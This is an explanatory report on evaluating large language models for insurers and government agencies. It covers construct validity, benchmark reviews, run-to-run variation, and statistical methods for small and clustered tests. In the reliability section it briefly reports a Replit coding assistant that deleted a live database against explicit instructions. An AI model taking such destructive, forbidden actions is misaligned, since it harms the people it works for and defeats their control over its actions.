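# Evaluating large language models for high-stakes use in business and government

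## What it means to evaluate a language model, and who needs to

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its developers train it by running a procedure over an immense number of examples, collected from across the internet, which adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model until its outputs come close to what the developers want. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this learning from data with conventional software, which follows hand-written instructions. As a result, nobody, including the developer, can tell by reading the code how well a model will summarise a contract or check a calculation, so someone has to test it on those tasks.

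An evaluation of a language model is any procedure that gathers evidence about how the model performs or behaves, in order to inform a decision. An insurer may have to decide whether to let a model handle claims, and a government may have to judge whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

### The parts of an evaluation

Researchers often compare models using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and breaks each into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A problem of this kind might ask how many rolls are left after a baker packs 12 into each of 4 boxes and sells 3 of the boxes. The phenomenon is what researchers want to measure, in this case multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short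 answers to the word problems. The metric is exact match, which means the model earns the point if its answer equals the one in the key. The claim is whatever someone concludes from the score, for instance that the model can reason its way through a calculation.

A test score can be misleading in several ways. A model may get the right answer because the problem was in its training data, or reason correctly but lose the point because it wrote the answer in an unexpected format. People can also conclude too much from a score. A company that sees 95% on GSM8K and concludes that the model can work out insurance settlements is making an assumption that no question in the test supports. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim based on it.

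Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, and that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The two figures are probably related. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns that automating scoring pushes evaluators towards tasks a machine can easily mark. Unlike arithmetic problems, most office work can't easily be marked by a machine.

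### Model and system

A model is the trained network alone, while a system is the model together with its instructions, tools, data, safeguards and users. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The model and the system often come from different companies, as when one firm designs a customer-service chatbot that runs on another firm's model. An agent is a system in which the model uses tools to take a series of actions rather than giving a single answer, and a scaffold is the software around the model that makes this possible.

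This report uses two imaginary systems as examples throughout. An insurer has an assistant that summarises claims files, which contain the policyholder's letters, repair estimates and medical notes. A claims handler reads the summary and decides what to pay. An intelligence agency has an assistant that summarises incoming reports for its analysts. Both assistants run on the same commercial model, and each handles 50,000 documents a year. Both buyers see the same published score for the model, but the score doesn't account for their instructions, documents or readers, which differ between the two systems.

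### Capability, reliability and harm

A system is capable if it can do a task at all, and reliable if it does so dependably. A model can be capable without being reliable. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote benchmark questions in several equivalent wordings, checked that the meaning was unchanged, and tested about twenty models on all the versions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and two other benchmarks, the typical model got 20 to 24% of the questions right in some wordings and wrong in others. Four models whose ordinary GSM8K scores were within 2.8 points of each other differed by up to 11.1 points in the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording.

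Suppose a model succeeds on a given question with probability *p* when someone picks the wording at random. Over *k* independently chosen wordings, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all of them succeed is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.8 and five wordings, these are 99.97% and 33%. Faghih and colleagues argue that the chance of at least one success matters where a person or a program can easily spot a failure and try again, and that the chance of success on every wording matters where failures may pass unnoticed. Summaries mostly belong to the second group, because a claims handler who relies on a summary to avoid reading the file cannot see that it has left out an injury.

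In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply to AI agents the wider sense of "reliability" that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. It includes consistency (the same result when the same task is repeated under the same conditions), robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and limits on how bad a failure can be. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, then reworded the instructions, injected faults into the tools and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy improved considerably over those two years, but reliability improved only slightly. The evidence is narrow because it comes from two benchmarks, one of them cut down to 26 tasks, with a single scaffold for each. But an agent that fails the same task five times out of five is consistent without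 being capable, so the distinction between reliability and accuracy holds regardless of this evidence.

Two systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against explicit instructions, and a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They measure an agent's harm by multiplying how often it breaks a rule by how severe the breaches are. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the rest would otherwise get a fairly good average.

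Those are malfunctions, but harm can also come from a system that works properly for someone with bad intentions. Bengio and colleagues treat this malicious use as a separate category of risk, and effects on society at large, such as changes in the labour market, as a third. For someone judging a model's dangers, a higher score on planning cyberattacks is a worse result.

### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

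For decades, software companies have tested a program by choosing an input, writing down the output it should give, and comparing that with the actual output. Testers call whatever decides between pass and fail the oracle. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains why language models usually lack one. People can phrase a request in endless ways, and the model's behaviour is very sensitive to phrasing, so real confidence may require tests on millions of inputs. Paying people to write the correct answer for each is not feasible. A company that rents a ready-made model also has no labelled examples left over from training, because it did not train the model.

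Often a task has no single correct answer. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) lists summarisation among the tasks with many acceptable outputs, which differ in style, structure and level of detail. Two good summaries of the same claims file may have almost no sentences in common. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) add in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that what counts as acceptable can depend on whether the reader is a product manager or a technical lead.

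Outputs also vary from run to run, partly by design, since models normally pick each next word with an element of chance. But they can vary even when the operator turns that randomness off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times with the randomness set to zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because a server processes many users' requests in batches, whose size varies with traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the machine adds up numbers, which changes the rounding errors. With modified code, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a timing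 test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Customers who use a model through a hosted service cannot count on such a fix, because these services still do not guarantee identical outputs, as *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes.

Variation between repeated runs seems to affect correctness less than wording does. Faghih and colleagues turned randomness off and found that repeated runs of the same wording differed in whether the answer was right in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases, while different wordings of the same question differed in up to 16.4%. Making a model perfectly repeatable would therefore remove only the smaller source of variation.

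Two other software testing practices fail for language models. Testers of conventional programs can measure what fraction of the code their tests have run, which gives them some idea of when to stop, but Huo and colleagues report that no accepted standard of this kind exists for agents. A failed test of a conventional program also points to a place in the code that a programmer can repair, but Terragni observes that the cause of a model's error may lie somewhere among billions of learned numbers.

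Terragni's own remedy is metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model's answers relate to each other as they should, so testers don't need to know the right answer. If a tester paraphrases a question, for example, the answer should stay the same. Terragni's group ran some 560,000 such tests on three older models, using 36 relations, and found violations in 18% of cases on average. When the researchers examined 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. The technique is therefore an easy way for the insurer or the agency to detect possible problems whenever the model or its instructions change, but a poor basis for deciding whether the summaries are good enough.

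A single language model also has thousands of uses, most of which its developer has never heard of. The developer can't test them all, the way the maker of a payroll program can test its one job, so much of the testing falls to the people who deploy the model.

### Four parties and two questions

Developers evaluate their models to improve them and to decide whether to release them. Commercial buyers, such as the insurer, evaluate a product to find out whether it is worth having. Benefits offices, military staffs, intelligence agencies and other government users evaluate for much the same reason. Government examiners such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, whether or not any department plans to use them.

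Buyers and government users mainly ask "will it do my job?". Examiners ask "could it do serious harm?". Developers have to answer both.

Existing benchmarks serve the first question badly, according to Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*. They describe a "decision-maker's dilemma": the available scores answer developers' questions, such as whether a model can solve a standard set of equations, and a manager has to guess from them whether the tool will save staff time or create rework. Much depends on how people phrase requests, interpret the replies and work around the tool, and benchmarks treat all of that as noise. Schwartz and Waters are promoting a programme of large trials to fill the gap, so they have an interest in its being wide. The complaint from the military side is similar, however. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, an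 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, holds that Silicon Valley and the Pentagon both struggle to know whether AI works in the real world. Its authors counted 8,208 benchmark studies of language models in 2025, against 54 in 2022, and only about 2% concerned defence. (They too are proposing a project of their own, and the count comes from a simple search of one preprint repository.)

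The second question calls for a different kind of evidence, as the formula for repeated attempts shows. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten is useless to the insurer. But if someone who wants to misuse it can recognise a success and is free to try fifty times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%, assuming the attempts are independent. An examiner therefore tries to draw out the model's best performance, while a buyer needs to know how it performs in ordinary use.

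The burden of proof differs too. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An insurer, by contrast, would want evidence that an assistant is useful before buying it.

Within the first question, how much evidence is enough still depends on the decision at stake. Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Suppose 1% of the insurer's summaries, or 500 files a year, leave out something important. If the handler opens the file before paying, most of the omissions add a few minutes' work each. If the insurer later lets the same model, with the same score, settle small claims from the summary alone, those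 500 omissions become wrong payments that nobody has looked at. The agency faces the same step, again with no change in the model or its score, when analysts who used summaries as an introduction to reports start using them to choose which reports to open.

### The methods

Evaluators have five main ways of gathering evidence:

- **Automated benchmarks:** software puts a fixed set of items to the model and scores the answers without a person judging each one.
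- **Expert grading:** specialists judge the outputs by the standards of their own profession.
- **Adversarial testing,** or red-teaming: testers deliberately try to make the system fail or to get past its safeguards.
- **Uplift trials:** experimenters compare what people achieve with the model and without it.
- **Monitoring in use:** the operator records how the system performs, and what goes wrong, once it is at work.

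Benchmarks are the cheapest place to start. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Monitoring provides the evidence closest to what a buyer wants to know, but only after the decision to deploy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest splitting that decision into stages. An organisation could keep an agent in a closed pilot until it meets minimum thresholds for consistency and safety, much as an aircraft must be certified before it carries passengers.

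## Whether a test score measures what the user cares about

Suppose the model behind the insurer's assistant scores 91% on 10,000 multiple-choice questions from insurance qualifying exams. The score is precise, because luck in the selection of so many questions would shift it by only about half a point either way. But the exam questions test the model's knowledge of insurance, and the insurer wants to know how often the model will leave an injury out of a summary. Another 10,000 exam questions would improve the score's precision but not its construct validity, which concerns what the score is evidence for.

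### Five kinds of evidence

Psychologists met this problem first, because they measure things like depression that no instrument can read off directly. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, trace the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who treated construct validity as one of several separate properties of a test. Samuel Messick later argued that the other properties are all evidence for it, and modern validity theory follows Messick. Five kinds of evidence matter most for the two assistants:

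| Kind of validity | What it requires | Claims assistant | Intelligence assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks right to people who know the job | Handlers recognise the test files as ordinary claims files | Analysts recognise the test reports as the sort they read |
| Content | The items cover every important part of the job | The files include medical notes and disputed estimates as well as tidy letters | The reports include contradictory and doubtful sources |
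| Predictive | The score forecasts performance in actual use | Models with higher scores later omit fewer injuries | Models with higher scores later drop fewer warnings |
| Convergent | The score agrees with other measures of the same ability | Senior handlers who grade the summaries rank the models in a similar order | A second test of faithful summarising gives a similar order |
| Discriminant | The score agrees less with measures of other abilities | A general-knowledge quiz gives a different order | A test of fluent writing gives a different order |

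A test can do well on one kind of validity and badly on another. Alaa and colleagues give the example of the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s. A 1982 review found that it captured six of the nine diagnostic criteria for depression, partly covered two more, and left out agitation. Its content validity was therefore incomplete, even if its scores predicted which patients would later need treatment.

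Professional exams have high face validity, which is the weakest of the five kinds. Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models tested them on public benchmarks built from medical exams. Examiners have refined those exams over decades by watching how human candidates later perform. A person who passes probably has other skills that the exam doesn't test, such as taking a patient's history, but there is no reason to assume the same of a model. Alaa and colleagues propose matching exam questions to real patient records and checking whether the models that do well on the questions also do well on the records. Their first experiments found significant gaps. The insurer could run the same check on closed claims, where it already knows which facts mattered.

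### How benchmark designers handle validity

Few benchmark designers are this thorough. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model screened out most of those. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark.

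Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". So nearly 60% of the benchmarks had either no definition or a disputed one. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easy to get, supplied all the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the items in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

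Of the tests reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of validity. That figure is generous, because the reviewers counted cases where the designers merely suggested that their test captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. For 31.2% of the tests, the designers compared their results with a more realistic setting, which is closer to what a buyer needs.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the phenomenon, measure only that, choose items that represent the whole task, and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination (test items reaching a model before the test), use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the claim to validity. Some of this advice also applies to a buyer who builds a private test. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, which can cause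 a model to fail, so the insurer should check whether a summary failed because of its content or only its layout. The insurer should also check which files it tests. Bean and colleagues point out that a calculator-free maths exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses the exam is a poor guide to performance on larger numbers. Similarly, a test that used only files the insurer had already digitised neatly would be a poor guide to performance on the rest.

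The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some of the most influential, and it stops in 2024. The screening model may also have discarded relevant papers. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two reviewers independently read a sample of 46, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but no plausible amount of disagreement would raise 16% to a majority.

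### Defence, and the problem of a yardstick

A buyer may also find that no benchmark exists for the intended use. The CSIS count mentioned earlier, which put defence at about 2% of benchmark studies, came from a search of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. CSIS doesn't give its search terms or explain how it decided that a study concerned defence. The count would also leave out classified tests, which wouldn't be on a public website, and good general benchmarks, such as one for summarising, even if they suited the intelligence agency perfectly. It is therefore better evidence of what academics study than of what the Pentagon lacks. Most of the defence studies CSIS found dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity, which leaves little on planning or command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous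 AI Benchmarking* also says that the Defense Department has no standardised, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety.

CSIS argues more broadly that defence has no unit of value. It contrasts defence with SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real faults in published software. Each fix can be priced at what a programmer would have charged for it. A military plan has no such price, because it has to balance risk to the force against risk to the mission while the intelligence keeps changing.

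The coding half of this contrast is weaker than it looks, because a price per fault is a saving only if programmers actually save the time. CSIS itself cites a study in which developers took longer when they used AI tools. The dollar figure can't establish predictive validity, since calculating it already assumes that validity.

High-level military strategy has no unit for measuring the quality of advice, because nobody can rerun a crisis to see how different advice would have turned out. Professionals can still agree on a standard. In February 2026 the US Army War College gave ChatGPT a mock version of its oral comprehensive exam, with questions on allied strategy and military culture, and graded the answers by the college's usual criteria. ChatGPT earned an A-minus in all three categories. Whether that grade predicts sound advice in a real crisis is as doubtful as it is for medical exams.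 Much defence work isn't strategy, though, and can be measured in units that differ from task to task. An intelligence agency can count the warnings missing from its summaries, just as an insurer can count missing injuries, and CSIS proposes measures such as decision time saved and errors reduced.

### Estimating abilities from many scores

When evaluators have no outcome to check test scores against, they can still compare the scores with each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, rank 53 models. It groups the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure. If the benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, two tests of reasoning should rank the models more similarly to each other than either does to a test of knowledge.

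Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same label often didn't agree more closely with each other than with benchmarks under other labels. Capability benchmarks with different labels frequently agreed as well as those with the same label, which suggests that "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores are hard to tell apart. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. In some cases the scoring format mattered more than the subject. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak agreement doesn't prove a test is bad, because two designers may have had different but reasonable ideas of bias. A buyer who reads "low bias" in a product sheet still needs to ask which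 idea the test used.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to estimate the abilities behind the scores. The starting point is the latent factor model, which psychologists use for intelligence and personality tests:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of one model's scores, *f* is the model's strength in a few underlying abilities, *L* gives the weight of each ability in each test, and *e* is the error specific to each test, such as error caused by an awkward answer format. Software finds the weights that best reproduce the scores of many models. If two tests measure the same ability, that ability should have a large weight in both, but not in a test of something else.

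Language models complicate this because bigger ones do better at nearly everything. Kearns fitted the standard factor model to 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that ranges from logic to sarcasm. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the sets had in common, and it rose with model size. Kearns takes it for a stand-in for size and proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which each ability depends on size directly:

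*f* = *w* log *n* + *ε*

In this equation, *n* is the number of adjustable connection strengths in the model, *w* is how fast each ability grows with size, and *ε* is whatever size doesn't explain. Kearns also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for guessing and flattens near 100%.

With both changes, the analysis found three factors instead of a single big one, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, common-sense judgement, and keeping track of several steps. The size term seems to have contributed little to the split, since a version with the curve alone produced 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size improved two standard indices that balance fit against complexity, but measures of fit alone became slightly worse.

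The other comparison was with observational scaling laws, a 2024 method that reduces scores to a few weighted averages and does not allow for error in individual tests. Kearns left out each of the 19 sets in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of models to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new method, 1.47 for the older one and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. But the improvement over the older method was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and one set of questions accounted for about 70% of it. All the questions were also multiple-choice and rather artificial. The new method lets researchers test what their benchmarks have in common, but so far it has not clearly improved forecasting, and it does not predict how a model will handle claims files.

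### Whether one general score is enough

That 72% factor suggests an objection to the concern with validity. If models that do well on one benchmark do well on nearly all of them, a buyer may not need a valid test of claims summaries, because they could pick the right model using any decent general score.

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Even between benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, the median was 0.68. Epoch AI also publishes an index that combines 59 benchmarks into one number for each of 264 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation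 among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

A buyer cares more about whether general scores predict performance on something like paid work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this on a public leaderboard from July 2026, using 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve imitate professional work or multi-step tasks with tools. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Allowing for three separate abilities raised that to 81% with the best-fitting statistical method, but made predictions worse with some others. Because the eleven always included the other three work benchmarks, the 77% doesn't measure how well academic tests alone would predict the hidden scores. Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four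 at once.

Tests designed for one occupation take extra effort and don't clearly do much better than generic ones. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares generated benchmarks for individual occupations with GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. The average correlation was 0.67, and the occupational tests matched or beat generic ones in most cases.

But part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2023 scores lower than a model from 2026 on almost anything, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. In Zhu's data, release date alone explained about half the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the trend over time, that factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error on the fall included no change. An insurer choosing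 this month is comparing models of about the same age, so this source of agreement is missing. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found that the leading component of four benchmarks shrank from 92% of the variation to 64% as models specialised in reasoning appeared, but the 64% figure is based on four models.

In Zhu's test, predictions from the general average typically missed by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out the models' scores are). If the errors for two models are independent and follow a bell curve, the typical error in the predicted difference between them is √2 × 0.47, or about 0.67. A buyer who picks a model predicted to be one standard deviation ahead on the task would then get the better model about 93% of the time. If the predicted lead is 0.2, as it might well be between two current rivals, this falls to 62%.

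General scores are even less dependable for complete systems. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. In planning, the public ranking of 20 teams correlated at 0.69 with their ranking on hidden tasks. In carrying out the work, the correlation for 13 teams was −0.13, though with so few teams the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.45. The teams had built different software around their models, and the insurer and the agency have also built software around theirs.

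How well a general score predicts performance beyond the benchmarks depends on why benchmark scores tend to agree. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or developers may be working separately on every skill their customers ask for. One sign of the second is a weaker pattern in the data, in which some models, mostly from Anthropic's Claude family, are unusually good at agent tasks and less good at vision and advanced maths. Epoch AI calls this only a bit of evidence, and suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be a stronger sign. The question matters more to the agency than to the insurer. If developers have to work on each skill separately, a high general score is weak evidence of skill with intelligence reports, which few developers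 will have had any reason or opportunity to train on.

Even a perfect correlation would only let the insurer rank the models. To decide whether to buy any of them, the insurer also needs to know whether the best one omits an injury from one file in a hundred or one in ten. All the correlations here are between one test and another, and measuring what handlers achieve with an assistant requires trials with the handlers themselves. A general score is a cheap and fairly safe way to cut thirty candidate models to four. To choose among the four, or to reject them all, the insurer needs a test on its own files.

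## Sampling error, repeated runs and rare failures

Suppose the insurer has the assistant summarise 200 closed claims files and asks senior handlers to check each summary. The handlers accept 170, or 85%. The insurer wants to know how well the assistant will summarise the 50,000 files it will handle next year, but the score covers only these 200, and a different 200 would have given a somewhat different score.

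### How precise a score is

Statisticians express this luck of the draw as a standard error, the typical distance between the score on a sample and the score on an unlimited supply of similar items. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent items, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.85 × 0.15/200) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from 80% to 90%. (If the insurer repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.) The insurer can conclude that the assistant falls short of a 95% requirement, but not whether it meets one of 83%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*, halving the margin takes four times as many files, and a margin of one point takes about 5,000.

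Suppose a rival model gets 162 of the same 200 files right, or 81%. If the insurer treats the two scores as separate samples, the interval for the difference runs from −3.4 to 11.4 points, so either model could be better. But both models summarised the same files, so the insurer can set aside the ones on which they agree. Say both passed on 160 files and both failed on 28, while the first model alone passed on 10 and the rival alone on 2. If the models were equally good, each of those 12 files would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen only about 4% of the time. Comparing the models file by file also narrows the interval for the difference to between 0.7 and 7.3 points.

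Comparing models question by question works because models of similar accuracy tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this method can reveal differences several times smaller than a comparison of averages can. But a buyer who makes many comparisons can still mistake luck for a real difference. Six equally good candidates form 15 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance threshold there is a fair chance that at least one pair will appear to differ.

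### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A model may summarise a file well on one run and badly on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls this variation between runs "prediction noise" and separates it from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce prediction noise but not data noise, which can only be reduced by adding questions.

Which noise matters depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) defines two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions the test could have included. The insurer cares about generalized accuracy because it will be processing new files, not those 200 closed ones.

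Take an assistant that always succeeds on 150 of the files, always fails on 10, and succeeds half the time on the other 40. Its average is still 85%. The variance of its results has a part within files, *W* = 0.05, which comes from the 40 uncertain ones, and a part between files, *B* = 0.0775, which comes from some files being harder than others. With *K* runs per file, the standard error is √(*W*/(*Kn*)) for benchmark accuracy and √((*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*) for generalized accuracy. The 95% margins are then:

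| Runs per file | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±4.9 points |
| 5 | ±1.4 points | ±4.1 points |
| 25 | ±0.6 points | ±3.9 points |

By running every file 25 times, the insurer would learn almost exactly how the assistant performs on these 200 files, but hardly anything more about the next 50,000. Spending the same effort on new files would help much more, although someone would have to check each one.

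Many evaluators report one accuracy figure without saying which kind they mean. The simple formula at the start of this section gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, shows that the choice can change a conclusion, because some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on a science test but not in generalized accuracy. A seller could truthfully advertise the higher score on that test, even though it doesn't establish that the model is better at science questions in general.

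Keller and colleagues recommend analysing results with a generalized linear mixed model, a method that other sciences have long used. In its simplest form, the chance *p* that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

A model with ability 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (*d* = 0) and a 27% chance on one with difficulty 3. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties from the full record of right and wrong answers. It treats the questions as random draws from a larger population, usually one whose difficulties follow a bell curve. This assumption makes it possible to generalize to questions that were not in the test.

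NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave similar accuracy estimates to plain averaging, with narrower intervals. It also showed that chemistry questions were the hardest for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions. An insurer therefore shouldn't assume that the assistant will get wrong the same files that its handlers find hard.

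The method can also separate *W* from *B*. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and spotting invalid arguments. A model tended to get a given table question consistently right or wrong, and those questions differed more from each other, while results on the same argument question varied more from run to run. The extra precision depends on the method's assumptions. If typed claims files are all easy and handwritten ones nearly impossible, a single bell curve describes their difficulty badly. NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check for this.

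Agents' scores can vary enough between runs to reverse a comparison. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at repairing real software faults, using three models and two scaffolds. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and turning off the models' deliberate randomness didn't remove the variation. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from a single run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which describes an experiment of the same design and size, reports that detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs of the whole test, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. Results for a single task can vary much more. On an expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.80 on one run and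 0.10 on another, while a second model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

### Small and clustered tests

Running thousands of test items is too expensive when each is a long task. An agent can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computing on a single task, according to the AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement, so examiners often have only a handful of results. The usual formula for the standard error fails with so few results. If a model succeeds on all 20 tasks in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that intervals based on this formula are usually far too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommend replacements that are just as easy to calculate. A simple Bayesian method treats every success rate as equally likely at first, then updates on the 20 successes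 and puts the true rate between 84% and 99.9%.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, extend the Bayesian approach to tests with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their method, developed at UK AISI, uses the fact that results come in layers, with repeated runs inside questions, questions inside topics, and topics inside broader domains. It lets results in one topic inform the estimate for another, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose the intelligence agency's assistant averages 80% over many regions, and regions typically differ from that average by 10 points. In one region the agency has only five reports, and the assistant summarised two of them well. In a simplified version of the calculation, the weight on the region's own result is

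0.10² / (0.10² + 0.8 × 0.2/5) ≈ 0.24,

so the estimate for the region is about 70%, not 40%. With 20 good summaries out of 50, the weight would be 0.76 and the estimate about 50%.

Pooling reduces the risk of overreacting to three bad summaries. But if the model handles the language of that region's reports poorly, the 40% figure may be right, and pooling will hide the problem until more data arrives. The agency should treat the pooled estimate as a reason to test more reports from the region, especially if missing a warning there would do serious harm. When Luettgau's group used the method to compare two models, they found differences similar to those from conventional tests, so its main benefit in that trial was a fuller account of the uncertainty. It also requires more skill, because the analyst has to choose starting assumptions and check that the calculation has worked.

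The uncertainty matters most near a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a developer that treats a score above 25% on some dangerous task as a cause for concern, and ask whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% risky. They argue for a rule based on probability. For example, an examiner could treat the threshold as crossed unless there is 95% confidence that the model's true success rate is below 25%. A model tested on 20 tasks would then count as below the threshold only if it succeeded on no more than one.

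Clustering also widens the margin of error, because ten reports about the same explosion are not ten independent tests. If the agency's 200 test reports cover 20 events, with ten reports on each, and results within an event have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 reports provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. The margin of error on an 85% score then grows from 5 percentage points to nearly 10.

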